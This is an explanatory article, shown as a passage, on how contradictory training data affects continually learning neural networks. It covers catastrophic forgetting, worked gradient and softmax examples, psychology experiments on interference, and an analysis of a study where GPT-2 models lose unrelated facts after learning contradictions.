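# How contradictory training inputs affect the stability of continually learning systems

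## Continual learning, contradiction and stability

Continual learning is training in stages or as a stream, with each stage starting from the model that the last one produced. For most neural networks, developers instead collect the data first and then train on all of it together. A system that keeps learning will eventually receive data that conflicts with what it learned before. For example, a museum may change its closing day, or one user may reject an answer that another praised. Researchers want to know how such a conflict affects the rest of the model, and whether contradictory data does more harm than an equal amount of ordinary new data.

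### Weights, gradient steps and the order of the data

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large language model has billions of them. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, describes learning as what happens when a model updates its weights, which start as random numbers that training adjusts until the outputs become useful. Each answer depends on a great many weights, which also affect many other answers, so a weight does not correspond to a fact.

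Training changes the weights by gradient steps. Take a network with a single weight of 0.5, which it multiplies by the input. For an input of 2 the output is 1, but the training example gives 3 as the right answer, or target. A formula called the loss expresses how wrong the output is; with squared error the loss here is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, in this case 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller loss. A gradient step moves the weight against the slope by a small fraction of it, and that fraction is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.05 the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8, and the loss falls to 1.44. In general:

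new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Real networks do this for all their weights at once, with the loss averaged over a batch of examples. Examples outside the batch are not part of that average, but if their answers depend on the same weights, those answers also shift, for better or worse.

When a developer shuffles the whole dataset before training, each batch is a small sample of all the data. If a training step makes the network forget an earlier answer, the example behind that answer usually appears again soon, and a later step corrects the error. Training in stages removes this correction. Once the second stage begins, nothing in the data reinforces the first stage's answers, and the network may lose them abruptly. This is called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989 in small networks that learned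 addition facts.

The order of the training data also determines how a model resolves a contradiction. Suppose the training text contains "the museum closes on Mondays" ninety times and "the museum closes on Tuesdays" ten times, with no dates. A language model learns to assign probabilities to the next word, and if the sentences are shuffled, its best prediction is about 90% Monday and 10% Tuesday. If the Monday sentences all come first and training on the last ten goes on long enough, the model ends up predicting Tuesday. If the museum has changed its closing day, Tuesday is correct, and shuffling removes the only evidence for it.

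Retraining on all the data, old and new, avoids forgetting, but it requires storing the old data and processing it again each time, and sometimes that data no longer exists. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied maintenance models at Bosch that had to cover 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations entered production while older ones stayed in use, and the machines generated too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the baselines, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

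Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, and it can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA might add to it the product of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, which together have 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% as many.

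The comparison is a good one, but freezing the old weights does not protect the old answers. The layer computes with the sum of the frozen matrix and the added one, so an adapter (the trained add-on) can change answers it was not meant to change. Freezing does guarantee that removing the adapter restores the original model. How much LoRA can teach is less clear. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, concluded in 2025 that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning in most training done after a model's initial training, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026). According to Transformer, LoRA suits small updates and fails on large changes of skill. Both may be right, since few ordinary fine-tuning jobs attempt such large changes.

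### Stability and plasticity

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) defines stability as the ability to retain performance on earlier tasks, and plasticity as the ability to learn from new data. The two often conflict because, according to *FIRE* (2026), strong stability can make a model rigid, while too much plasticity makes it lose past knowledge. In a lookup table, which is an extreme case, changing one row leaves the others intact, but the table can't answer a question that has no row. A neural network often can, because its answers share weights, but this sharing also means that learning a new answer risks damaging old ones.

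A continually learning model can lose some stability and some plasticity at once, although the term "stability–plasticity trade-off" suggests that losing some of one brings a gain in the other. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey written largely at Huawei, argues that repeated rounds of updating accumulate interference and gradually make a model's internal representations rigid, so that it absorbs less from each later round.

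Much of the later evidence depends on the distinction between novel and contradictory updates. A novel update trains the model on something for which it has no answer yet, while a contradictory update, which some papers call a dissonant update, gives a new answer where the model already has a different one. To learn a novel update well, the model has to add the new answer and keep everything else. With a contradictory update, it also has to discard the old answer without losing anything else. For example, if a museum moves its closing day from Monday to Tuesday, the model should change its answer about which of those days is good for a visit, but not its answer about the ticket price.

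### Four kinds of conflict

Conflicts differ in what the model ought to do once training is over, and it is easy to run them together.

In the museum example, the fact has changed. The new answer should replace the old one, except when someone asks about last year, when the old answer was still correct.

A body of training data contains inconsistent feedback when its labels, ratings or rewards disagree about the same or equivalent behaviour and none supersedes the others. For example, one teacher might give an essay a B and another might give it a D. Someone then has to decide whether the model should learn one teacher's standard, some average, or the fact that teachers differ.

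Drivers keep left in Britain and right in France. Both rules remain correct, so the model needs to associate each with its country. If a training example omits the country, "drive on the right" looks exactly like a correction of "drive on the left". Similarly, the Bosch models still needed what they had learned about the older configurations, because those configurations were still running.

General rules can also conflict. Suppose a hotel receptionist is told never to give a guest's room number to a caller, and to do whatever helps in an emergency. The receptionist can almost always follow both rules, and a trainer could teach them from thousands of examples without including a contradictory pair. The rules conflict only when both apply, as when a woman calls to say that her father, a guest with a heart condition, has stopped answering his phone. The receptionist then needs a ranking of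 the rules or some judgement about this caller.

A gradient step does the same calculation in all these situations, adjusting the weights to bring the output for a given input closer to the target. Whether the model learns "right" in place of "left" or alongside it depends on the context the developer included in the example, such as the country, date or source. A developer who mistakes a difference of context for a changed fact will train the model to stop giving a correct answer, and may well record the update as a success.

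### Measuring stability

The simplest measure is accuracy on the revised facts, the share for which the model gives the new answer after the update. A model can score perfectly on this measure and still do very badly elsewhere, so researchers also test unrelated knowledge, meaning items the model learned earlier that no later update mentions or contradicts. Retention is the share of items learned earlier that the model still gets right after later training. If a model knew 700 unrelated facts before the update and still gets 630 of them right, its retention of unrelated knowledge is 90%.

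Consistency across rewordings shows whether the new answer depends on the phrasing of the training example. The tester asks one question in several wordings and records the share that produce the model's most common answer. If three wordings out of four produce "Tuesday" and the fourth produces "Monday", consistency is 75%. A model that wrongly answers "Monday" to all four scores 100%, so the figure means little unless accuracy is reported too.

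Average forgetting covers a whole sequence of tasks. For each earlier task, take the best accuracy the model reached on it before the final stage and subtract its accuracy at the end, then average the differences. In this invented example a model learns three tasks, one per stage:

| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on task 1 | 88% | 92% | 70% |
| Accuracy on task 2 | – | 85% | 75% |
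| Accuracy on task 3 | – | – | 90% |

Task 1 peaked at 92% and ended at 70%, a loss of 22 points. Task 2 lost 10 points. Average forgetting is therefore (22 + 10) / 2 = 16 points. The average excludes Task 3 because no training followed it.

Papers define these measures differently. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, defines stability as one minus average forgetting, and plasticity as the average success rate on each task right after the agent processes it. It combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. With 16 points as the forgetting term, the model in the table has a stability of 0.84, a plasticity of about 0.88 and a combined score of about 0.86. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) measures stability as the average change in performance on earlier tasks, so a model scores higher if it improves on old tasks while learning new ones.

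Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 test questions right both before and after an update may have lost 100 correct answers and gained 100 others. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts individual items. Its forgetting rate is the share of all test items that the model got right before training and wrong after, and its incremental learning rate is the share that it got wrong before and right after. Both rates would be 10% in this example. Retention, the share of the 700 originally correct answers that stayed correct, would be about 86%.

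None of these formulas handles contradictory updates by itself. When a fact has changed, the system is supposed to lose the old answer. A tester who marks the museum question with last year's answer key will count a successful revision as forgetting, so the revised items need a new key and a separate score.

### How developers update deployed models

As of November 2026, the developers of the largest models still update them in batches and release each result as a numbered version. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of one another. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November with a knowledge cutoff of June, about five months earlier. Outsiders cannot tell from a version number whether the developer continued training the previous weights or started again. Jiang and colleagues describe both practices,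 and catastrophic interference is a risk only when training continues from the previous weights.

A model's weights stay fixed after release. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is reading notes from a separate database, according to Transformer. Some researchers count improvements to such notes as continual learning. In *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, the model's weights never change, and each round of training revises an external store of prompts and skills. 极客公园 reports that Mind Lab, a Chinese research group, thinks stored memories may also come to conflict as they accumulate.

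A lawyer guessed in a Mint column this year that probably only safety concerns stop AI labs from releasing models that update their own weights during use. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, gave a more mundane reason in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: customers trust a model that works today as it did yesterday, and one that kept learning could behave differently for different users.

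Smaller, specialised products are updated much faster. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains Tab on which suggestions people accept and reject, and has said it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and gather data for the next training step. For Composer, its larger coding model, the cycle takes about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into reward scores, adjusts all the weights, and tests the new checkpoint before release. The process they call real-time is therefore a quick succession of batches. Jackson and colleagues describe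 the training signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches. Pooling reactions on that scale inevitably puts users with opposite tastes into the same batch.

Trajectory, a start-up, retrains open models weekly for companies such as the legal-software firm Harvey. MediaPost reports that the company wants to update them hourly or at every interaction. Fully live learning, with an update at every interaction, exists mostly in prototypes. Google's Titans design, for instance, has a small memory module that changes its own weights during use while the main model stays frozen. 极客公园 wrote in July 2026 that no team had yet built a deployed model that could complete the whole loop of acting, gaining experience, finding a signal in it and writing the lesson back into its own weights.

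## How a reversed target disturbs shared weights

Psychologists studied contradictory updates in people long before anyone trained a language model. In their standard task, a person memorises a list of cues (A), each paired with a response (B), and then memorises a new response (C) to each cue. For example, the cue might be the nonsense syllable "dax", with "regal" as B and "sleek" as C. The experimenter then measures how much of the A–B list the person still remembers. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a neural network on a version of this task, and it forgot far more than people do.

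### People and networks on the same task

The human figures come from a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood. *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall* (Delprato, 1968) describes the design. People practised an A–B list of eight syllable–adjective pairs until they completed it once without a mistake, then started on the A–C list. Different groups stopped after 1, 5, 10 or 20 A–C trials. Everyone then saw the eight syllables and had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each. Some earlier tests had asked for only one response, so a person who remembered both might have given just the stronger one. Because this test gave people time and space for both, a missing B response is better evidence that they had forgotten it.

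People's recall of the A–B list declined gradually as they practised the A–C list. McLaren reports in *APECS* that by the time they got more than 90% of the A–C list right, they could still give about half of the B responses. Results from control groups suggested that time alone did not explain the drop.

McCloskey and Cohen's network received one input pattern for the cue and another that marked which list the answer should come from. The network learned every pair when they mixed the two lists during training, but when they trained it on A–B first and A–C afterwards, it lost nearly all the B responses before it gave a single correct C response. After an amount of A–C practice that left people still able to recall half of the A–B list, the network could produce almost none.

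Such a collapse can happen without a contradiction. In their other experiment, the network learned the 17 sums that add one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, and then the 17 that add two. The only sums in both sets, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, had the same answers in each. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the second, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth.

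Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the addition experiment without the shared sums, which left 16 in each set. On average, their network got 8.6 of the 16 ones problems right after one pass through the twos, and 2.8 after five. The coding of the digits helps explain this. Each digit switches on three neighbouring input units, consecutive digits share two of those units, and one further unit stands for addition. The problems 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 share six of their seven active units, though their answers are 4 and 5. Training on a new sum is therefore much like training on an old sum with a changed answer.

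A network can score low on earlier material and still retain some of it. After 40 passes through the twos, Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained the network on a set that included the ones, and accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes. French cautions that later researchers also found deeper losses, from which networks did not recover as quickly.

Animals may show something similar. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They switched back to 40 seconds no faster than they had switched to 8, so the 8-second training may well have erased what they had learned before. Rats that had first learned both delays in the same period could switch rapidly between them. Perhaps it is people's gradual forgetting that needs explaining, though rats pressing a lever is a very different task from people learning adjectives.

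### Why one correction moves other answers

A linear model is simple enough to show where the damage comes from. It multiplies each number in the input x by a weight and adds the results. This operation is called the dot product, and the output is written f(x) = w·x. With weights w = (1, 0.5) and input x = (0.6, 0.8), the output is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.

Suppose a developer trains the model on a single item x until its output equals a target t. The squared error is (w·x − t)², and its gradient with respect to the weights is 2(w·x − t)x. This is just x multiplied by a number, so every gradient step moves the weights along the direction of x. Training ends at w + ax for some number a, and the condition (w + ax)·x = t gives a = (t − w·x) / (x·x). The output at any other item x′ has meanwhile changed by a(x·x′), or

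change at x′ = (x·x′ / x·x) × (t − w·x)

The fraction measures overlap, the degree to which the two items use the same weights in the same proportions. The bracket is the error, the new target minus the current output. If either is zero, the output at x′ does not change.

Suppose x1 = (1, 0) and x2 = (0.6, 0.8) both have target 1. The weights (1, 0.5) fit them exactly. The developer then reverses the target for x1 to −1 and trains on x1 alone. The error is −1 − 1 = −2, so the weights become (−1, 0.5). The overlap between x1 and x2 is 0.6, so the output at x2 changes by 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, falling from 1 to −0.2, although the target for x2 has not changed.

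For comparison, take a novel item with the same overlap of 0.6, a current output of 0 and a target of −1. The error is −1, so training on it lowers the output at x2 by only 0.6, to 0.4. The contradictory update lowers it by twice as much because the old answer was positive, which makes the error twice as large.

The formula has no separate term for contradiction, so a novel item with a target of −2 would do as much damage as the reversal did. In this model, a contradictory update is harmful because it produces a large error and because items that agreed with the old answer often overlap with the revised item. In a real network too, if contradictory examples start with larger errors than novel ones, they also cause larger weight changes, which may explain any difference in damage.

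Whether a shift counts as damage depends on how x2 relates to x1. If x2 rewords x1, its answer should also change to −1, so a fall to −0.2 is too small. The same fall is too large if x2 is a separate fact. Reducing the overlap protects the separate fact but makes the new answer depend more on the wording of the training example.

The damage to x2 was avoidable. The weights (−1, 2) give −1 at x1 and 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1 at x2, so they fit the new target at x1 and preserve the old answer at x2. Training on x1 alone cannot reach them, because the second number in x1 is zero, so the gradient never changes the second weight. Of all the weights that fit the new target, gradient descent reached the set closest to the original (1, 0.5). That set, (−1, 0.5), is a distance of 2 away, while (−1, 2) is 2.5 away. Keeping the change in the weights small therefore doesn't guarantee small changes in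 other answers.

### Deep networks and confident old answers

In a deep network, the input passes through layers of hidden units, so the overlap between two items depends on how they use the weights in all the layers. For one very small gradient step, the change at x′ is still proportional to the error at x times a dot product, now between the gradients of the outputs at x and x′ with respect to the weights. Those gradients change as the weights change, so the overlap before training only roughly predicts the damage after thousands of steps. French describes "weight cliffs", places where moving the weights even a small distance destroys earlier learning.

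One researcher attributes catastrophic forgetting largely to overlap between patterns of activity in the hidden units. In support, he showed that forgetting fell significantly when he altered training so that each item strongly activated only a few hidden units, provided the network did not have too many patterns to learn. Later work found that networks with similar sparse patterns generalised less well to new items and were worse at telling items apart.

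Language models differ from the linear model in another way. They give every possible next word a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct word. Its gradient is p − 1 with respect to the correct word's score and pᵢ with respect to the score of any other word i, where pᵢ is that word's probability. Gradient descent therefore raises the correct word's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers each wrong word's score in proportion to pᵢ.

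Suppose a model assigns a 94% probability to Monday as a museum's closing day and 1% to each of the other six days, and the new target is Tuesday. The first training step raises Tuesday's logit at a rate of 0.99 and lowers Monday's at a rate of 0.94, so the gap between them closes at a rate of 1.93. If the model had no information about the museum, each day would start at one in seven. The step would then raise Tuesday's logit at a rate of 0.86 and lower Monday's at a rate of 0.14, and the gap would change at a rate of 1.

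The confident model's scores must also change more. A ratio of 94 to 1 means Monday's score starts ln 94, or about 4.5, above Tuesday's. Training changes the weights from the first step, but Monday remains the top answer until Tuesday closes that gap. If training continues until Tuesday leads by as much as Monday once did, the difference between their scores will have changed by 9.1. For the unknown museum, where the two days start level, reaching the same lead takes a change of 4.5.

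This difference can determine whether the model still answers a similar question correctly. For example, a second museum really does close on Mondays, and Monday also has a lead of 4.5 for that museum. For simplicity, the example assumes that training changes only the final layer and that the overlap between the two museums' hidden patterns is 0.6. The contradictory update reduces Monday's lead for the second museum by 0.6 × 9.1, or 5.5, so the top answer wrongly becomes Tuesday. The novel update reduces it by 2.7, so Monday remains the top answer.

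Measured by accuracy, the damage would be total in the first case and zero in the second, though the underlying shifts differ only by a factor of two. This may partly explain why forgetting looks so abrupt. An old answer's lead over the alternatives can shrink for a long time before the model's answer changes, and if many answers have similar leads, they fail at about the same time. How often contradictory updates cause this in real language models has to be measured, since training them changes all the layers and their overlaps vary.

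### When one set of weights can satisfy every task

In the two-item model, each training example restricts the weights to a line. An output of −1 at x1 requires the first weight, w₁, to be −1, which is a vertical line if w₁ is on the horizontal axis. An output of 1 at x2 requires 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1, which is a sloping line. The lines cross at (−1, 2), so those weights fit both examples.

The weights that fit the old target for x1, which is 1, and those that fit the new target, −1, form two parallel lines, so no weights fit both. If a developer trains on the two targets in equal proportion, the squared error is smallest at an output of 0, which matches neither target. If the fact has changed, the developer can fix this by dropping the old example from the training data, but if two teachers disagree and neither outranks the other, there may be no basis for dropping either example.

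A marker in the input can make conflicting answers compatible. Suppose the model has one input for the cue, one that is on during the A–B list and one that is on during the A–C list. The full input is then (1, 1, 0) with target 1 under A–B, and (1, 0, 1) with target −1 under A–C. The weights (0, 1, −1) produce both targets.

Training on one list after the other still does harm, because both versions of the cue use the first weight. If the model starts with all its weights at zero and learns the A–B version and then the A–C version, its output for A–B falls from 1 to 0.25. Without a marker, it would fall to −1. McCloskey and Cohen's network had such a marker and still forgot. The same network had found suitable weights when it trained on the mixed lists, so it forgot because training on the lists in sequence did not find them.

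Knoblauch and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, treat the general problem with set theory. Each task has a set of acceptable weights, and a learner that never forgets has to stay inside the overlap of all these sets. They prove that doing this optimally requires perfect memory of the past and is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows manageably with the problem's size.

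The two-item model illustrates why memory matters. Suppose someone knows that the current weights are (1, 0.5) and that the model has learned x1 and one other item with target 1, but doesn't know what the other item is. If it is (0.6, 0.8), the right weights after the reversal are (−1, 2). If it is (0, 2), the right weights are (−1, 0.5), and moving to (−1, 2) would change a correct output of 1 to 4. The current weights are the same in both cases, so choosing the right repair depends on keeping the old example, or enough information to reconstruct what it required.

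NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many ordinary updates may be easy. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that existing methods are practical, approximate solutions to a hard problem. They also think their result explains why methods that store past examples, such as replay, have generally done better than methods that only restrict changes to the weights.

Repeated visits to the old tasks make the problem much easier. Evron and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study a linear model that fits a series of tasks, possibly returning to each of them many times. They define forgetting as the average loss on the tasks seen so far, and call it catastrophic only if the worst case over all permitted collections of tasks fails to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. This definition requires that some set of weights fit every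 task, since otherwise the average loss could never reach zero. For certain task orderings, they prove that the worst case does approach zero.

The two-item model follows this pattern if the developer alternates between x1 and x2. The output at x2 is off by 1.2 after the first retraining on x1, by 0.43 after retraining on x2 and then x1 again, and by 0.16 after another round. Each round multiplies the remaining error by 0.36, the square of the overlap. McLaren makes the same point about networks with hidden layers. If training alternates between two sets of associations for long enough, it eventually reaches weights that capture both.

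How long this takes depends on the overlap. At 0.6, three rounds cut the error by more than 90%. At 0.99, the same reduction takes 115 rounds, and the weights that fit both items are about (−1, 14.1), far from the original (1, 0.07). The model can in principle fit opposite answers to two nearly identical questions, but it has to magnify the tiny difference between them. If the inputs are identical, alternating between them swings the output between 1 and −1 forever.

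These results offer limited reassurance to a developer whose data arrives only once. Under Evron and colleagues' definition, a network that forgot everything it had learned on its first pass but recovered after a hundred rounds would not count as catastrophically forgetting, even though it would have given wrong answers for most of that time.

A larger network might avoid some of the conflict by storing different items in weights that overlap less. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of hidden units without much success. Hewson, Sloman and Dubova tested a much wider range in *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024). They defined capacity as the smallest number of hidden units that could memorise the data, and built networks with 0.5, 1, 10 and 100 times that number. The targets mixed a general rule with random noise, so the researchers could test memory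 for the rule and for individual pairs separately.

Hewson and colleagues trained networks on one set of associations and then on a conflicting set for the same inputs, running every simulation 100 times. Networks with 10 or 100 times the necessary capacity retained significantly more of both the rule and the individual pairs than the smaller networks did, which is good evidence that spare capacity reduces forgetting. But as Hewson and colleagues describe the task, no marker indicated which set to recall. A network could give only one output for each input, so it could not reproduce both answers exactly, whatever its capacity.

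### How similarity affects the loss

In the formula, the similarity between tasks affects both the overlap and the error, so interference does not simply increase with similarity. Suppose the correct answers all follow one rule, which the weights (1, 1) capture, but the model has learned only x1 = (1, 0) and has weights (1, 0). It then learns the item (0.6, 0.8). The correct output is 1.4 and the model gives 0.6, so the error is 0.8. Training on this item shifts the output at x1 by the overlap times the error, which is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

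If the new item is closer to x1, say (0.9, 0.44), the overlap rises to 0.9 but the error falls to 0.44. The model's existing answer was already nearly right. The shift at x1 is then only 0.39. Compare this with what happens when a developer reverses the target of an item the model has already learned, from 1 to −1:

| Overlap between the trained item and the other item | Shift at the other item when the trained item is new and follows the same rule | Shift at the other item when the trained item's target is reversed |
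|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

When the data is consistent, moderately similar items interfere most, with the damage peaking at an overlap of about 0.71. Very similar items interfere little because there is little left to learn from them. When a target is reversed, however, the error stays at 2 regardless of similarity, so the most similar items are disturbed most.

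According to French, McRae and Hetherington showed in 1993 that catastrophic interference disappears from a network's later learning if the network first trains on random samples from a highly regular domain. The network has already learned the regularities, so new examples resemble what it knows and cause small errors. Pretraining may protect a language model in the same way when it learns new material that follows familiar patterns. It doesn't protect the model when a new fact contradicts an old one, because the better the model learned the old answer, the larger the initial error. An arbitrary new fact, such as the closing day of a museum that has just opened, falls somewhere between these two cases.

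In human experiments, even purely novel material can cause forgetting. In one common design, people learn an A–B list and then a D–C list, which has new cues and new responses. No cue has changed its answer, yet people still forget some of the A–B list. Delprato reports McGovern's 1964 explanation that people link responses to the general setting (the room, the task and the fact of being in an experiment) as well as to their cues. The setting stays the same across both lists, so the D–C list replaces the old responses linked to it. In the linear model, an input that stays on for every item would have a similar effect, since two items that differed in every other respect would still overlap.

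Postman, Keppel and Stark found in 1965 that people forgot much less of the A–B list when the two lists used different kinds of response, such as adjectives in one and letters in the other. They were testing the account that the old response comes to mind while the person practises A–C, turns out to be wrong and weakens as a result. On this account, an old adjective comes to mind less often when the new list calls for letters, so it weakens less. This resembles the softmax calculation, where a training step lowers a wrong answer's score in proportion to its current probability, but the resemblance doesn't show that people learn by gradient descent.

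## How much unrelated knowledge contradictory facts destroy

In the museum example, reversing a confident answer shifted the scores for a similar museum twice as far as teaching a new answer did. That calculation assumed a fixed overlap and a single trainable layer. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger difference in real language models. GPT-2 small still got about 93% of 2,000 earlier, unrelated facts right after learning 1,000 new facts, but only 18.2% after learning 1,000 contradictory ones.

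### Two thousand unrelated facts

Clemente and colleagues, of Huawei and the French research institute EURECOM, took most of their material from CounterFact, a dataset of about 17,000 short statements, each paired with a false alternative. One statement gives Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as French. The researchers found only about 600 of these facts that GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with about 124 million weights, had already learned.

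In the novel condition, the model learned 2,000 statements and then 1,000 others, and the researchers tested it on the first 2,000. In the contradictory condition, it learned 2,000 old facts and 1,000 newer ones, and was then trained on different answers for the newer ones. For example, the model might learn that Darrieux's mother tongue is French and later that it is English. The researchers then tested it on the 2,000 old facts, such as the band Anaal Nathrakh coming from Birmingham. None of the contradictions mentioned these old facts. Each result averages five runs with different selections of facts.

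The researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 contradictions. Under plain fine-tuning, GPT-2 small got 10.7% of the old facts right after 10 contradictions, 23.8% after 100 and 18.2% after 1,000. (All figures from this study come from the preprint's first version, from February 2025.) The model learned the contradictory statements with at least 99% accuracy each time, but when the researchers reworded them, it gave the new answer only 58%, 43% and 44% of the time, respectively.

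Oddly, ten contradictions did at least as much damage as a thousand. If the model got about 93% of the old facts right before the last round, it lost roughly 1,650 correct answers after ten contradictions, or 165 per contradiction. It lost about 1,500 after a thousand, or 1.5 per contradiction. If each contradiction damaged only the facts that overlapped with it, a thousand should have done far more damage than ten. The ten-contradiction runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so the extra damage from ten may not be real.

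This suggests that much of the damage came from something the runs had in common, such as the learning rate. The researchers chose their training settings by checking how well a model learned 10,000 facts, which led them to use a learning rate of 0.0005 for GPT-2 small. A rate that suits 10,000 facts may be much too high for training repeatedly on ten sentences. They used sets of 10 and 100 only for contradictions, so they did not measure how much damage ten novel facts would have done.

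GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, showed the same contrast between novel and contradictory updates. In GPT-2 XL, novel facts did even less damage to the 2,000 old facts than in the small model. Clemente and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the 2,000 facts are a smaller share of a larger model's knowledge, and it may have lost knowledge that nobody tested.

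### Training only some of the neurons

Not updating the weights that old facts depend on might protect those facts. Clemente and colleagues tried this by adding up the gradients at each neuron during earlier training, then training only a chosen group of neurons and freezing the rest by setting their gradients to zero. In their experiments, a neuron is one output of a weight matrix along with the weights that feed it, and GPT-2 small has about 83,000 of them.

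They compared several ways of choosing the group of neurons. "Plastic" neurons had the smallest accumulated gradients, meaning earlier training had made little use of them. "Candidate" neurons had the largest gradients on the new facts, so changing them could quickly teach the model those facts.

For novel facts, plastic neurons worked well. The model got more than 98% of the old facts right even when 20,000 of these neurons were free to change, though it needed many of them to learn the new facts. For contradictions, the results were much worse. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy on the 2,000 old facts and the second is accuracy on the contradictory facts:

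| Neurons trained in GPT-2 small | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.7% / 100% | 23.8% / 99.8% | 18.2% / 99.1% |
| 8,000 plastic | 90.9% / 2.0% | 43.3% / 5.9% | 21.8% / 28.3% |
| 20,000 plastic | 73.5% / 75.2% | 31.7% / 58.6% | 7.7% / 99.6% |
| 8,000 candidate | 59.6% / 98.8% | 54.2% / 96.9% | 19.9% / 99.6% |

The model that kept 90.9% of the old facts learned almost none of the new ones. When only 4,000 neurons were plastic, old-fact accuracy after ten contradictions rose to 96.5%, but the model learned nothing. A model that barely changes keeps nearly everything it knew, so these figures are not evidence that it can take in contradictions safely.

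Plastic neurons probably learn slowly because the model's answers hardly depend on them. Training has to change such neurons' weights a lot to change an answer, and large changes can disturb answers that small ones would not. When 20,000 plastic neurons did learn 1,000 contradictions, the model got only 7.7% of the old facts right, fewer than with plain fine-tuning.

The model could lose old knowledge even when it failed to learn the contradictory facts. With 8,000 plastic neurons and 100 contradictions, it learned 5.9% of the new answers but lost more than half the old facts. GPT-2 XL also forgot many old facts in runs where it failed to learn the contradictions.

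The softmax gradient may explain this, since it sharply lowers the probability of an old answer the model is confident in, starting from the first step. If that also makes words like "French" and "Birmingham" less likely after many other prompts, the model could lose old answers well before it learns new ones. This is only a guess, because Clemente and colleagues report how often the models were wrong but not which wrong answers they gave.

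The damage depends on the training method as well as the contradictions. After ten contradictions, the model trained on 8,000 candidate neurons had learned 98.8% of the new answers and still got 59.6% of the old facts right. With plain fine-tuning, the model learned the new answers about equally well but got only 10.7% of the old facts right. With 1,000 contradictions, the advantage of training candidate neurons almost disappeared. Small differences between strategies deserve little weight, since two of the paper's tables report different old-fact accuracies (19.4% and 15.9%) for training 8,000 randomly chosen neurons on 1,000 contradictions.

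### Was the contradiction responsible?

Clemente and colleagues conclude that neural networks may have a fundamental problem with contradictory information. But their two conditions also differed in the amount of training. Under plain fine-tuning, they trained each model until it had learned the new facts, which took about twice as many epochs (full passes through the training data) when those facts were contradictory. Longer training without the old facts is more likely to disturb them.

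The LoRA runs partly answer this objection because they used the same settings for both kinds of update. With no extra epochs, the models learned the contradictions poorly but still lost many of the old facts, so the extra epochs can't be the whole explanation. However, the same settings can still change the weights by different amounts, because training a model to contradict a confident answer starts with a larger error, as in the museum example.

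The contradictory condition also had an extra stage. The obvious control would be to train the model on another 1,000 novel facts in a third stage, but Clemente and colleagues don't report one. It probably wouldn't change the conclusion much. If one set of novel facts reduced accuracy on the old facts from nearly 100% to 93%, a second set with a similar effect would reduce it to about 86%, still far above 18%.

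It is harder to judge whether the result applies to current models, because the largest model in the study, GPT-J, dates from 2021. A larger model might be better able to learn a contradiction without disturbing other facts, as spare capacity helped in Hewson and colleagues' small networks. But GPT-2 XL and GPT-J both lost unrelated knowledge, so a few billion weights aren't enough to prevent the damage under this kind of training.

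Each fact was also just a short statement with a short answer, and the replacement answer was arbitrary. A new medical guideline, by contrast, would normally come with a date, an explanation and changes to related advice. That context might help a model change only the right answers, or it might give it more old answers to unlearn.

### How far an update moves the model

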